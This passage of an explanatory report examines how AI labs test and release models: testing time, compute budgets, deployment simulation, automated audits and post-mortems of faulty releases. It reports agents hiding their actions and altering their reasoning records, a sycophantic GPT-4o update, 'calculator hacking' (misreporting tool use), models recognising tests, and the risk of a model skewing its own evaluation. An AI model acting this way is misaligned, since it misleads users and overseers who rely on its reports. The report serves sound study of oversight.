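Other evidence supports several of the details. Anthropic's August risk report described a "Model 2" that staff used heavily and the company had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Altman said the same month that OpenAI's unreleased models showed varying degrees of misalignment (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Manning said that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to hide what they had done and alter the record of their reasoning.

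Labs can withhold a model for reasons other than danger, though. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to sell, and that Model 2 was one of them. In October, METR's reviewers thought the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. That judgment may not hold for the stronger models that Mills's sources had in mind.

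Insiders see things that customers can't. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) compares a research run at Anthropic, in which a model produced 31 million tokens (pieces of text) in about 36 hours, with the roughly 3 million that a $200-a-month subscription would allow in that time. An employee who has watched such a run has better grounds for worry than someone who has only used the public product, but may know little about the safeguards another team is preparing.

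Some sources also feared that executives would choose profit over safety, a prediction that no document can yet confirm or refute. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security and might hold back again even if doing so hurt the company.

Anthropic's spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is a serious problem for any plan to protect the public by keeping the strongest models inside the labs. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI had raised it in his comment on the July letter, warning that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems, beyond independent scrutiny.

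## What more testing time finds, and what automation can replace

Testers who get days instead of weeks have to skip several kinds of work, and money can make up for only some of it. A lab that wants to ask a model 100,000 questions can finish sooner by renting more computers. Automated red-teaming, in which one model writes attacks on another, speeds up in the same way. Other work takes calendar time however much the lab spends. Someone has to build each test, work out why it gives strange results and repair it. Engineers who fix a fault in the model have to test it again. Cells in a laboratory trial need time to grow, and testers have to run an agent for more than two weeks to see how it behaves in the third.

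### How the chance of finding a fault grows

Suppose a fault turns up on average once in 60 tester-days (a tester-day is one person testing for one day) and is equally likely to turn up on any tester-day. The chance that *n* testers find it within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−*nt*/60). One tester has an 11% chance of finding it in 7 days, 63% in 60 days and 95% in 180 days. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real model.

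Ten testers put in 70 tester-days in a week, which gives them a 69% chance of finding the fault. One tester working for two months has a slightly lower chance, so a lab could make up for a shorter testing period by hiring more testers.

Some faults appear only after long continuous use. For example, an agent might start to misread its own notes once it has several weeks of them. The last column of this table shows a fault that can't appear until the agent has been running for 21 days, and after that appears as often as the ordinary fault.

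| Testing | Chance of finding the ordinary fault | Chance of finding the delayed fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 tester, 7 days | 11% | 0% |
| 10 testers, 7 days | 69% | 0% |
| 1 tester, 60 days | 63% | 48% |
| 10 testers, 28 days | 99% | 69% |

Checking a repair can also take longer than making it. Engineers who know what triggers a fault can repeat the trigger and see the result within minutes. Otherwise, they have to wait to see whether the fault recurs. One tester not seeing it for a week is weak evidence that the repair worked, because a fault that was still there would stay hidden for that week 89% of the time.

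Once a model is public, its users test it far more than any lab can. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use answer billions a day. A failure that happens once in a million queries has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000, but would happen about 1,000 times in a billion queries.

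The same researchers tried to predict such failures from small tests. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still answer it once in 10,000 attempts, so they measured the probability *p* of a harmful answer to each query instead of recording a single pass or fail. They converted each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*). The highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they could fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to a much larger deployment.

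Forecasts of misuse risk among 90,000 queries, based on 900 queries, came within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. That is a wide margin for a release decision, and the method assumes that users' queries resemble the test queries. It can still replace a lot of testing for failures that depend only on how many queries the model receives, but it can't predict failures that depend on how long the model has been running.

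### What a larger computing budget brings out

Recent experiments on testing effort have mostly varied the amount of computing, counted in tokens, rather than the number of days. In one of the broadest, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and let each attempt run past the usual limit. A model could submit many answers per attempt, and in half of the attempts the researchers told it whether each answer was right.

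| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Limit in the experiment | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
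| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Extra computing raised scores on the software benchmarks only a little, probably because their usual limits were already generous. HealthBench scores also rose little, even though its usual limit was very low. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests this is because extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it covers only 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models.

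The results are more worrying for hacking, where a low score could lead a lab to release a model with weak safeguards. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed ten models' attempts at 71 hacking tasks, and all ten were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models attacked two simulated networks, and their performance showed no sign of levelling off as the budget grew.

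A low token limit also distorts comparisons between models. AISI estimates time horizons for hacking tasks, using a success rate of 80% instead of METR's 50%. For the best models, the horizon was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so the trend in time horizons over the past year was roughly 60% steeper at the higher limit. A lab that saves time by reusing its last test unchanged may therefore underestimate the new model by more than it underestimated the old one.

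Raising the token limit gets expensive. AISI found that each doubling adds about the same amount to the success rate on hacking tasks, so each further gain of that size takes as many additional tokens as the whole attempt up to that point. Longer tasks also need far more tokens. AISI estimates thousands for a job that a person could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's.

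The extra spending is sometimes wasted. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, an offensive security benchmark, rose with spending. On BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark, additional spending brought no meaningful improvement, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a relatively low cost. AISI has released optstop, a tool that stops a test once its estimate is precise or stable enough.

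How much of this work a lab can do in parallel depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the rate rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and the three newest models did worse with a split budget.

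A lab can run ten short attempts at once on ten computers, but it can't split one long attempt among them, because each step depends on the last. Even so, a long attempt probably takes hours or days, not weeks. These experiments are good evidence that testers need larger computing budgets, but only indirect evidence that they need longer testing periods.

### What evaluators do with extra weeks

Charnock and colleagues compare testing periods of one to three weeks with periods of at least 20 business days. In the shorter periods, evaluators rely on basic prompting, public benchmarks and existing tools, and can often find only obvious weaknesses. They usually lack the time to design a new test, adapt an old one, build a scaffold suited to the model or repeat a test that went wrong. With at least 20 business days, they can do all of this and run tests enough times to get statistically reliable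 results.

The comparison is plausible, but it comes from published work and discussions with experts, not from an experiment. It also assumes a fixed number of evaluators, so a longer period always means more hours of expert work, and the comparison can't show whether evaluators need more days or more colleagues. A larger team could repeat failed tests sooner, but designing a test is harder to divide up because the designers need to see early results before they know what to change.

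Deeper access to a model can save evaluators some time. If they can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, they need fewer runs for a precise estimate than if they see only its finished answers.

Elicitation can greatly change a test result. When Anthropic ran one automated test of research ability, Claude Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. A team with time for only the standard scaffold would have missed more than half of what the model could do on that test.

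Outside advice also takes time. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it trained versions of them to be as dangerous as it could make them, to estimate the worst that someone else might do. It then spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors, and changed the final training process in response to their recommendations. More computers would have helped with the training runs, but people still had to read the results, discuss them and revise the plan.

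Evaluators increasingly need new tests as models outgrow the old ones, and running the old tests faster doesn't meet that need. Opus 4.6 solved roughly 100% of Cybench when it had 30 tries at each task, and Anthropic said that it could no longer use its existing cyber benchmarks to track progress. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, the longest task in AISI's hacking tests takes a person 12 hours, which is too short to show where the best models start to fail. METR also said in June that it needed harder tasks.

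### A trial that outlasted its models

Trials with human participants are among the slowest parts of safety review. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

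In the AI group, 4 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the other group. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

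This is weak evidence that AI was no help, because so few people completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

More participants would have given a clearer answer but would not have sped up the lab work. To pass the cell task, for example, a participant had to thaw human cells and keep them healthy through three rounds of growth. The researchers also had to change the trial while it was running. Too few people could meet the original standard for the first task, using a pipette accurately, so on the second day the researchers added an easier one.

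The long schedule also revealed a change in opinion that a two-week trial would have missed. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

The models also changed during the trial, which began on 26 June 2025 with o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, among others. Participants got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. By then OpenAI had also released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

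Anthropic now releases a model about every seven weeks, so running an eight-week trial for each one would mean delaying releases or overlapping trials. Such trials are more useful for checking whether faster tests predict what people can do with a model's help. Models had already beaten experts on written biology tests, yet the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial gained much less from them than those scores might lead one to expect. This result may not hold for newer models or more practised users, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do.

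### Replaying old conversations to a new model

Automation has made more progress with ordinary conversations. In June 2026 OpenAI described a method called Deployment Simulation, which uses conversations with an old model to predict how a new one will behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out how it works:

1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
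2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Another model counts how often each known kind occurs, and this rate becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers repeat the count on real conversations and compare the two rates.

A lab only has to set up the system once, and can then cover more situations by replaying more conversations instead of writing new tests. This replaces some of the human work in the review with computation, which the lab can speed up by using more computers.

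The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

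The 92% figure covers only the nine kinds of prohibited content for which both methods could make a prediction. There were three changes of model, so the figure rests on at most 27 comparisons. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was right 84% of the time. Both figures leave out rates that stayed about the same, which a reviewer can't do before release because nobody yet knows which rates will change.

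Predicting the actual rates was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. But it was more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially, and those larger changes matter most to a release decision.

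The GPT-5.4 test was also not quite a forecast, because Williams and colleagues used a version of the system that they had updated after the model's release. They did fix their predictions before looking at the real rates.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the real system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do.

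Agents are harder to simulate because they read files, run programs and change things. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The OpenAI researchers therefore had a second model simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by the company's staff. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

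They then asked another model to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. This judge mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of this help, and 49.5% of the time when the second model had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A lab could use the method before its own staff get a model, when the existing review can be very brief.

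Simulation still misses faults that build up over time. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a similar system at the bank Nubank, which can run 100 simulated customer conversations in under ten minutes. The system caught failed tool calls before customers encountered them. But the bank replaced every tool that changes a record with a harmless imitation, so the simulation could not test what happens to stored data. OpenAI's method replays only the next reply or the last turn of a session, so it can't show what an agent would do after weeks of its own earlier decisions.

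The method also misses rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and it presents the method as an addition to red-teaming, not a replacement. The main study left out business customers, developers' direct use of the models, and conversations with attached files, where quite different problems could arise.

Outside evaluators can use a weaker version of this method without access to OpenAI's private data. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better. An evaluator with only a week could use the forecasts to choose what to examine first, but they aren't accurate enough to decide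 whether to release a model.

### Automated audits and tests that models recognise

In an automated alignment audit, one model looks for signs of misalignment in another. The clearest success comes from the OpenAI study. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an audit of simulated conversations would have found it before release. Williams and colleagues knew of no other significant new misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations from these releases. But they ran the audit after release, and they describe the result as limited evidence from one relatively common behaviour.

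The later error with GPT-5.4 shows how such an audit could fail. The researchers expected to detect new misbehaviour that occurred in at least about 3 of every 100,000 replies. The real rate of calculator hacking was more than ten times that threshold. But if the behaviour had been new in GPT-5.4, it would have appeared in only 1.7 of every 100,000 simulated replies, so an audit could easily have missed it.

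METR found gaps in Anthropic's review of Claude Opus 4.6, which combined automated tests with observations from pilot use. METR knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the alignment assessment had missed, and it suspected there was more. It still agreed that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe was very low, but said its confidence rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident, which is evidence that no audit before launch could have had.

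Models can also often detect when they are being tested. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It seems to have identified many of the tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while answering, so the researchers also looked for unprompted reasoning about oversight. They found it in 62% to 76% of the model's attempts at alignment tests, but in only 0.12% of real conversations.

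If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, giving testers more time may achieve nothing. In the simple model of fault-finding, the fault would never surface in a recognisable test, so the chance of finding it would be zero whether testing lasted 7 days or 180. Realistic conversations make tests harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. Tests of rare, extreme situations are harder to disguise because the situations are unusual.

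### Models that help to build their own tests

Labs also use models to build and run the tests. According to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic used the model extensively, through Claude Code, to debug the infrastructure for evaluating that same model, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the measurement of its own capabilities.

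Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it had found no evidence that the model had coherent, dangerous goals. That reasoning is partly circular, since some of the evidence came from an evaluation process that the model had helped debug. The conclusion may still be right. METR, which could take weeks of public use into account, also judged the overall risk to be very low.

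Even a model without harmful goals could do damage by mistake. Anthropic warned that, as schedules stay tight, its teams might accept code changes they don't fully understand. If a model misidentifies a test's purpose, its repair could make the test easier to pass without anyone noticing.

The Deployment Simulation study has a related weakness. GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier model in the same series, labelled the misbehaviour in both the simulated and the real conversations. If this grader failed to recognise some kind of deception, it would miss that deception both before and after release, and the forecast would still look accurate. The researchers had checked their graders, but they acknowledged that detecting deception often depends on a model revealing its intentions in its written reasoning.

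A lab could reduce these risks by having people check a sample of the labels and by giving the repair work to an older model or one from another company. People would still need time to read the changes, and an older model might take longer to find the faults.

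## Code review and post-mortems of faulty releases

When a lab changes a feature without retraining the model, the main check is usually code review, in which someone other than the author examines a change before it joins the shared codebase. Coding agents have made this check harder to do. Boris Cherny shipped 27 pull requests in one day, and a colleague would have needed nine hours to review each for 20 minutes.

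### How Anthropic reviews changes to Claude Code

Willison asked Wu and Shihipar in July 2026 whether a person reviews every line of Claude Code. They said it depended on the part of the product. An automated reviewer examines every pull request and often does most of the review. Important parts also have code owners, engineers who must approve any change to the area they are responsible for. Shihipar gave the system prompt as an example. Owners read all changes to the product's core, but the automated reviewer is increasingly the only one to check changes to the outer layers.

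Anthropic's engineers also give Claude the most freedom when it writes code for peripheral features, so some code gets little human attention at either stage. That is reasonable if a fault in such a feature affects nothing else, but even a minor feature of a coding agent may have access to the user's files.

Wu said it took more than six months to reach this point. At first, people reviewed everything. The team stopped human review of certain files once the automated reviewer was catching 100% of the issues in them. When a change causes an incident, the team works out how the automated reviewer could have caught it and adds the change to a test set, so that later versions don't get worse at finding such faults. The team also runs its tests on each new model before switching to it.

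This is a much better basis for trust than a general impression that the tool works well. But the 100% covers only issues that somebody found, so it leaves out any fault that both the person and the tool missed and that hasn't yet caused trouble. Wu didn't give the number of issues, and even a perfect record on 100 of them would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%.

Once people stop reviewing changes to a group of files, the team also can't compare the automated reviewer's findings with theirs. The team will learn of anything the automated reviewer misses there only through other tests, users' complaints or an incident. It could find these misses sooner by having people read a random sample of the changes, though Wu didn't mention doing so.

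Changes to the system prompt are harder to check because a prompt has no single correct output. Wu said the team lacked "complete confidence" that a given edit improved the product. The team mainly tests whether Claude makes good decisions and fixes bugs, and is adding tests for habits that annoy users, such as stopping after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue.

### The case for small, reversible releases

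Suppose each change to a product has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault. A team that saves up 50 changes for one large release has about a 40% chance of releasing at least one serious fault. If something breaks, any of the 50 changes could be the cause, and undoing the release also withdraws all the changes that worked. A team that releases the same changes one at a time will introduce just as many faults on average. But if a fault shows up immediately, the team knows which change caused it and can undo that change alone.

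Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) notes that small changes are easier to understand and safer to merge. A reviewer can hold a 50-line change in mind, but will probably skim one of 5,000 lines.

Large software companies limit the damage further by widening releases in steps. The blogger paddo (2026) describes several of these systems in *The Rollback Is the Product*. Amazon starts with one machine, moves to a small region and takes most of a week to reach everywhere. Vercel, a web hosting company, releases to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage. Stripe released its payments software 5,978 times in a year and automatically reversed 1,100 of those releases, while its systems stayed available more than 99.999% of the time. Stripe hasn't disclosed how many of the reversals were false alarms. Still, it stayed reliable while releasing about 16 times a day, which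 suggests that frequent releases aren't dangerous in themselves.

Real use also exposes faults that no tester thought to look for, especially in chatbots, because people use them for almost anything.

Prachi Jain and Sandhya Narayan of Netflix argue in *The Freeze Paradox* (2026), QCon San Francisco's advance announcement of a conference talk, that stopping releases has its own risks. Companies tend to freeze all releases after an outage. During the freeze, known bugs remain and security patches wait. When it ends, all the delayed changes go out together, creating the kind of large release engineers were trying to avoid.

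The talk's abstract gives no figures, but the reasoning is sound, especially for security patches. However, that reasoning applies to freezing all changes, and reviewing one risky change for longer doesn't hold up the others. Netflix itself sorts its services by importance and by how much damage a failure could do, then sets the controls to match.

The case for small releases also assumes that teams notice faults quickly. If a team merges 20 changes a day and takes 15 days to trace a complaint to its cause, it has 300 changes to check, six times as many as the team with the large release.

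### Evidence from companies that use coding agents

*The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), the latest report from DORA, a Google Cloud research programme on software delivery, measures teams by throughput (how many changes they deliver and how fast) and instability (how often those changes go wrong). It doesn't treat speed and reliability as opposites, and its high performers do well on both. DORA describes AI as an amplifier that helps teams with good automated tests and smooth release systems, and worsens other teams' problems. It also warns of a "verification tax", the time developers spend checking what AI has written.

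The 2026 report is mainly a guide to calculating financial returns, and its warning about instability draws on DORA's 2025 research. That research found that companies that used more AI tended to have less stable software delivery (Google Cloud, 2025). In a sample calculation in the report, the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. InfoQ (2026) makes clear that this increase is an assumption, not a measured effect.

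The number of code changes Spotify merged each month more than doubled as its developers used AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and the company reviewed its testing and its ability to undo releases. If a company doubles its changes and its failure rate stays at, say, 5%, it has twice as many failures. If the rate also rises to 6%, it has 2.4 times as many.

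Faros has more direct evidence, from the records of 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Faros sells software for measuring engineering work, so it benefits when managers worry about work they can't see. For each team, it compared the two quarters when developers used AI least with the two when they used it most.

| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
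| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |

The most relevant figure for safety review is the 31.3% relative rise in the share of changes that went unreviewed. If the share had been 10% before, it would have risen to about 13%. The figure excludes changes that only an AI tool had reviewed, so the outer layers of Claude Code wouldn't count as unreviewed.

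The median wait before a review began grew by 156.6%, and the review itself took more than five times longer than before. Faros thinks reviewers are working harder because much of the code isn't ready when it reaches them. Longer queues can coincide with more unreviewed changes, since people who have waited days for a reviewer have more reason to merge without one.

Faros's incident figures are hard to reconcile. If monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and incidents per pull request more than tripled, the number of pull requests must have fallen by over half. Yet each developer merged 16% more pull requests. Faros may have calculated the two incident figures from different groups of companies, or a few teams that started with almost no incidents may have raised the average percentage. The tripling is therefore weak evidence of how much more dangerous each change has become.

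The bug figures are more consistent, and they suggest a different problem. Bugs per pull request rose by 28.7%, but the size of pull requests grew by 51.3%, which works out to about 15% fewer bugs per line changed. This is a rough calculation from averages, and Faros hasn't yet tested whether larger changes explain the decline in quality. If they do, the main problem is how much developers put into each change. Coding agents would then be undermining the case for small releases by making large ones so easy to produce.

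The study has no comparison group either. Most teams used AI more as time went on, so the results would also reflect anything else that changed over those two years.

New Relic surveyed 200 American technology managers for *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026). Although 94% rated AI-written code as better than human code at review, 78% said that incidents had increased over the past year. Most (62%) also said their teams often or always trusted AI code enough to release it without checking every line.

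New Relic concludes that AI code looks good to reviewers and then fails in use. That may well be true, but the survey can't establish this because it collected opinions and didn't follow any change from review to failure. If a company doubled its output, its manager could truthfully report both better code and more incidents. New Relic sells software that monitors how programs behave after release, and it calls the gap a "strategic opening" for such products.

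Some of the damage may already be reversing. CircleCI sells tools that build and test code automatically. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, in its newsletter Confident Commit (2026), draws on 22 million automated runs from August 2026. The success rate on the main branch, the shared version of the code from which companies usually release, had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were fixing breakages sooner. Faros' analysis dates from March, so it would not reflect such a recovery. But CircleCI measures failures during building and testing, and a change can pass both and still harm users.

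These surveys and records show that review can fall behind when output grows, but none of them describe the labs themselves. In Faros' records, AI agents opened fewer than 1% of pull requests on their own initiative, whereas by July Claude Tag was landing 65% of pull requests from Anthropic's product engineers. The data therefore can't show whether Anthropic's more automated system has the same problem, and the company's own record of faults is better evidence for that.

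### Four faulty releases

OpenAI and Anthropic have published unusually detailed post-mortems, accounts of what went wrong and why, covering four faulty changes between them.

| Change | Released | Recognised | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's update to GPT-4o | 24–25 April 2025 | 27 April | rollback began 28 April and took about a day |
| Lower default effort in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | complaints began soon after release | 7 April, after 34 days |
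| Caching bug in Claude Code | 26 March 2026 | over a week to find the cause | 10 April, after 15 days |
| Length limit in Claude Code's system prompt | 16 April 2026 | within 4 days | 20 April, after 4 days |

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had retrained the model but kept its name, so the update fell between a new model and a new feature. OpenAI expected the update's effects to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance.

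The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update illustrates a problem with large releases, because nobody could tell from the separate tests how the changes would behave together.

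The update passed OpenAI's automated tests of ability and behaviour. It also went through safety tests, but the ones that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those to the old version, and the users seemed to like the update.

That comparison was poorly suited to finding this fault because OpenAI had used people's approval both to train the update and to judge it. A model that pleases users too much will do well on such a test, and running the test for another month would probably have strengthened the case for release.

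Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers instead of the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

With more time, these testers might have turned a vague feeling into examples that were harder to dismiss, but a test for sycophancy would have been a faster remedy. OpenAI already had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good. The second promise is probably more important, because testers will keep noticing problems that no test covers.

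OpenAI staff watched early use over the weekend, recognised the problem by Sunday and changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effects. They began restoring the old version on Monday. OpenAI was right to reverse the update so quickly, and the episode supports the argument that real use reveals faults that tests miss. It offers weaker support for staged release, because OpenAI had tried the update on a small group first and the trial did not reveal the problem, having measured the wrong thing.

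### Three faults in Claude Code

Anthropic published its post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on 23 April 2026, the same day as the podcast in which Wu said her team sometimes shipped a feature in a day. The post-mortem traces weeks of complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

The earliest change lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model at the medium setting was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent, so the company made medium the default and told users why.

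Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium. The company restored the higher default after 34 days. Its tests had detected the loss of quality before release, but it misjudged how much users would mind. More testing of the model wouldn't have shown this, but Anthropic could have found out by trying each setting with some users and asking which they preferred.

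The caching bug was an ordinary programming mistake. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, the program cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working, but increasingly without the reasoning behind what it was doing.

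The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, two levels of software tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's staff. These are nearly all the checks that Wu and Shihipar described in July. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested a version built for the public.

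Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty change, with access to all the relevant code. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on Claude Opus 4.7 but missed it on Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 three weeks after the bug, so giving the older reviewer a few more days in March would probably not have helped. The result is also a reason to be cautious about Wu's figure of 100%, because the bugs a reviewer misses may go unnoticed until a better reviewer checks the same code.

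A lab that gets a stronger model can use it to review old code changes and find faults that earlier reviewers missed, though this takes some computing power. This would help most with code that no person has read.

Engineers would have had a good chance of exposing the bug with a fairly simple test, in which they left a session idle for over an hour and then continued it for several turns. They can often speed up such tests by changing the program's clock. But someone has to think of the test, and this bug depended on a long pause that most short software tests would never include.

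The last fault was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic instructed it to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality. After the release, it ran a wider range of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time to see the effect of each. One test showed that the instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it immediately.

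The weeks of testing didn't make up for too narrow a set of tests. Small drops are also hard to detect. If a test has 500 tasks and a model solves about half of them, two runs typically differ by around 3 percentage points by chance alone. More tasks and repeated runs would help, and both mainly require computing power.

### Why the faults lasted so long

Wu defended fast shipping by saying that users report problems quickly and her team fixes them in the next release. The length limit lasted four days, which roughly fits that description. The other two faults lasted 15 and 34 days, though the team could have undone either change almost immediately once it decided to.

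From 26 March to 7 April, the lower effort setting and the caching bug both affected users, but in different sessions and in different ways, so the complaints looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic had started investigating in early March but at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Making one small change at a time makes faults easier to trace only if each change is understood before the next one arrives.

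Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had meanwhile cancelled their subscriptions and that security professionals had warned of potentially dangerous drops in code quality. One user accused the company of having "gaslit" people who complained.

Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact version that customers get. It also promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods" for changes that might make the model less intelligent. During a soak period, a change runs in limited use before everyone gets it. A gradual rollout can solve the problem of normal variation, because the company can compare people with and without the change on the same day. Suppose 2% of sessions normally lead to a complaint and a fault raises this to 2.2%. A company would need about 80,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A popular product could have that many in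 a day or so.

But a comparison group helps only if the company measures the right thing. OpenAI had one and still approved its update. As paddo points out, showing a change to 5% of users for six hours does not help if the problem appears only in complaints three weeks later. An agent's soak period should therefore last at least as long as the tasks people give it.

### Haste, overruled warnings and missing tests

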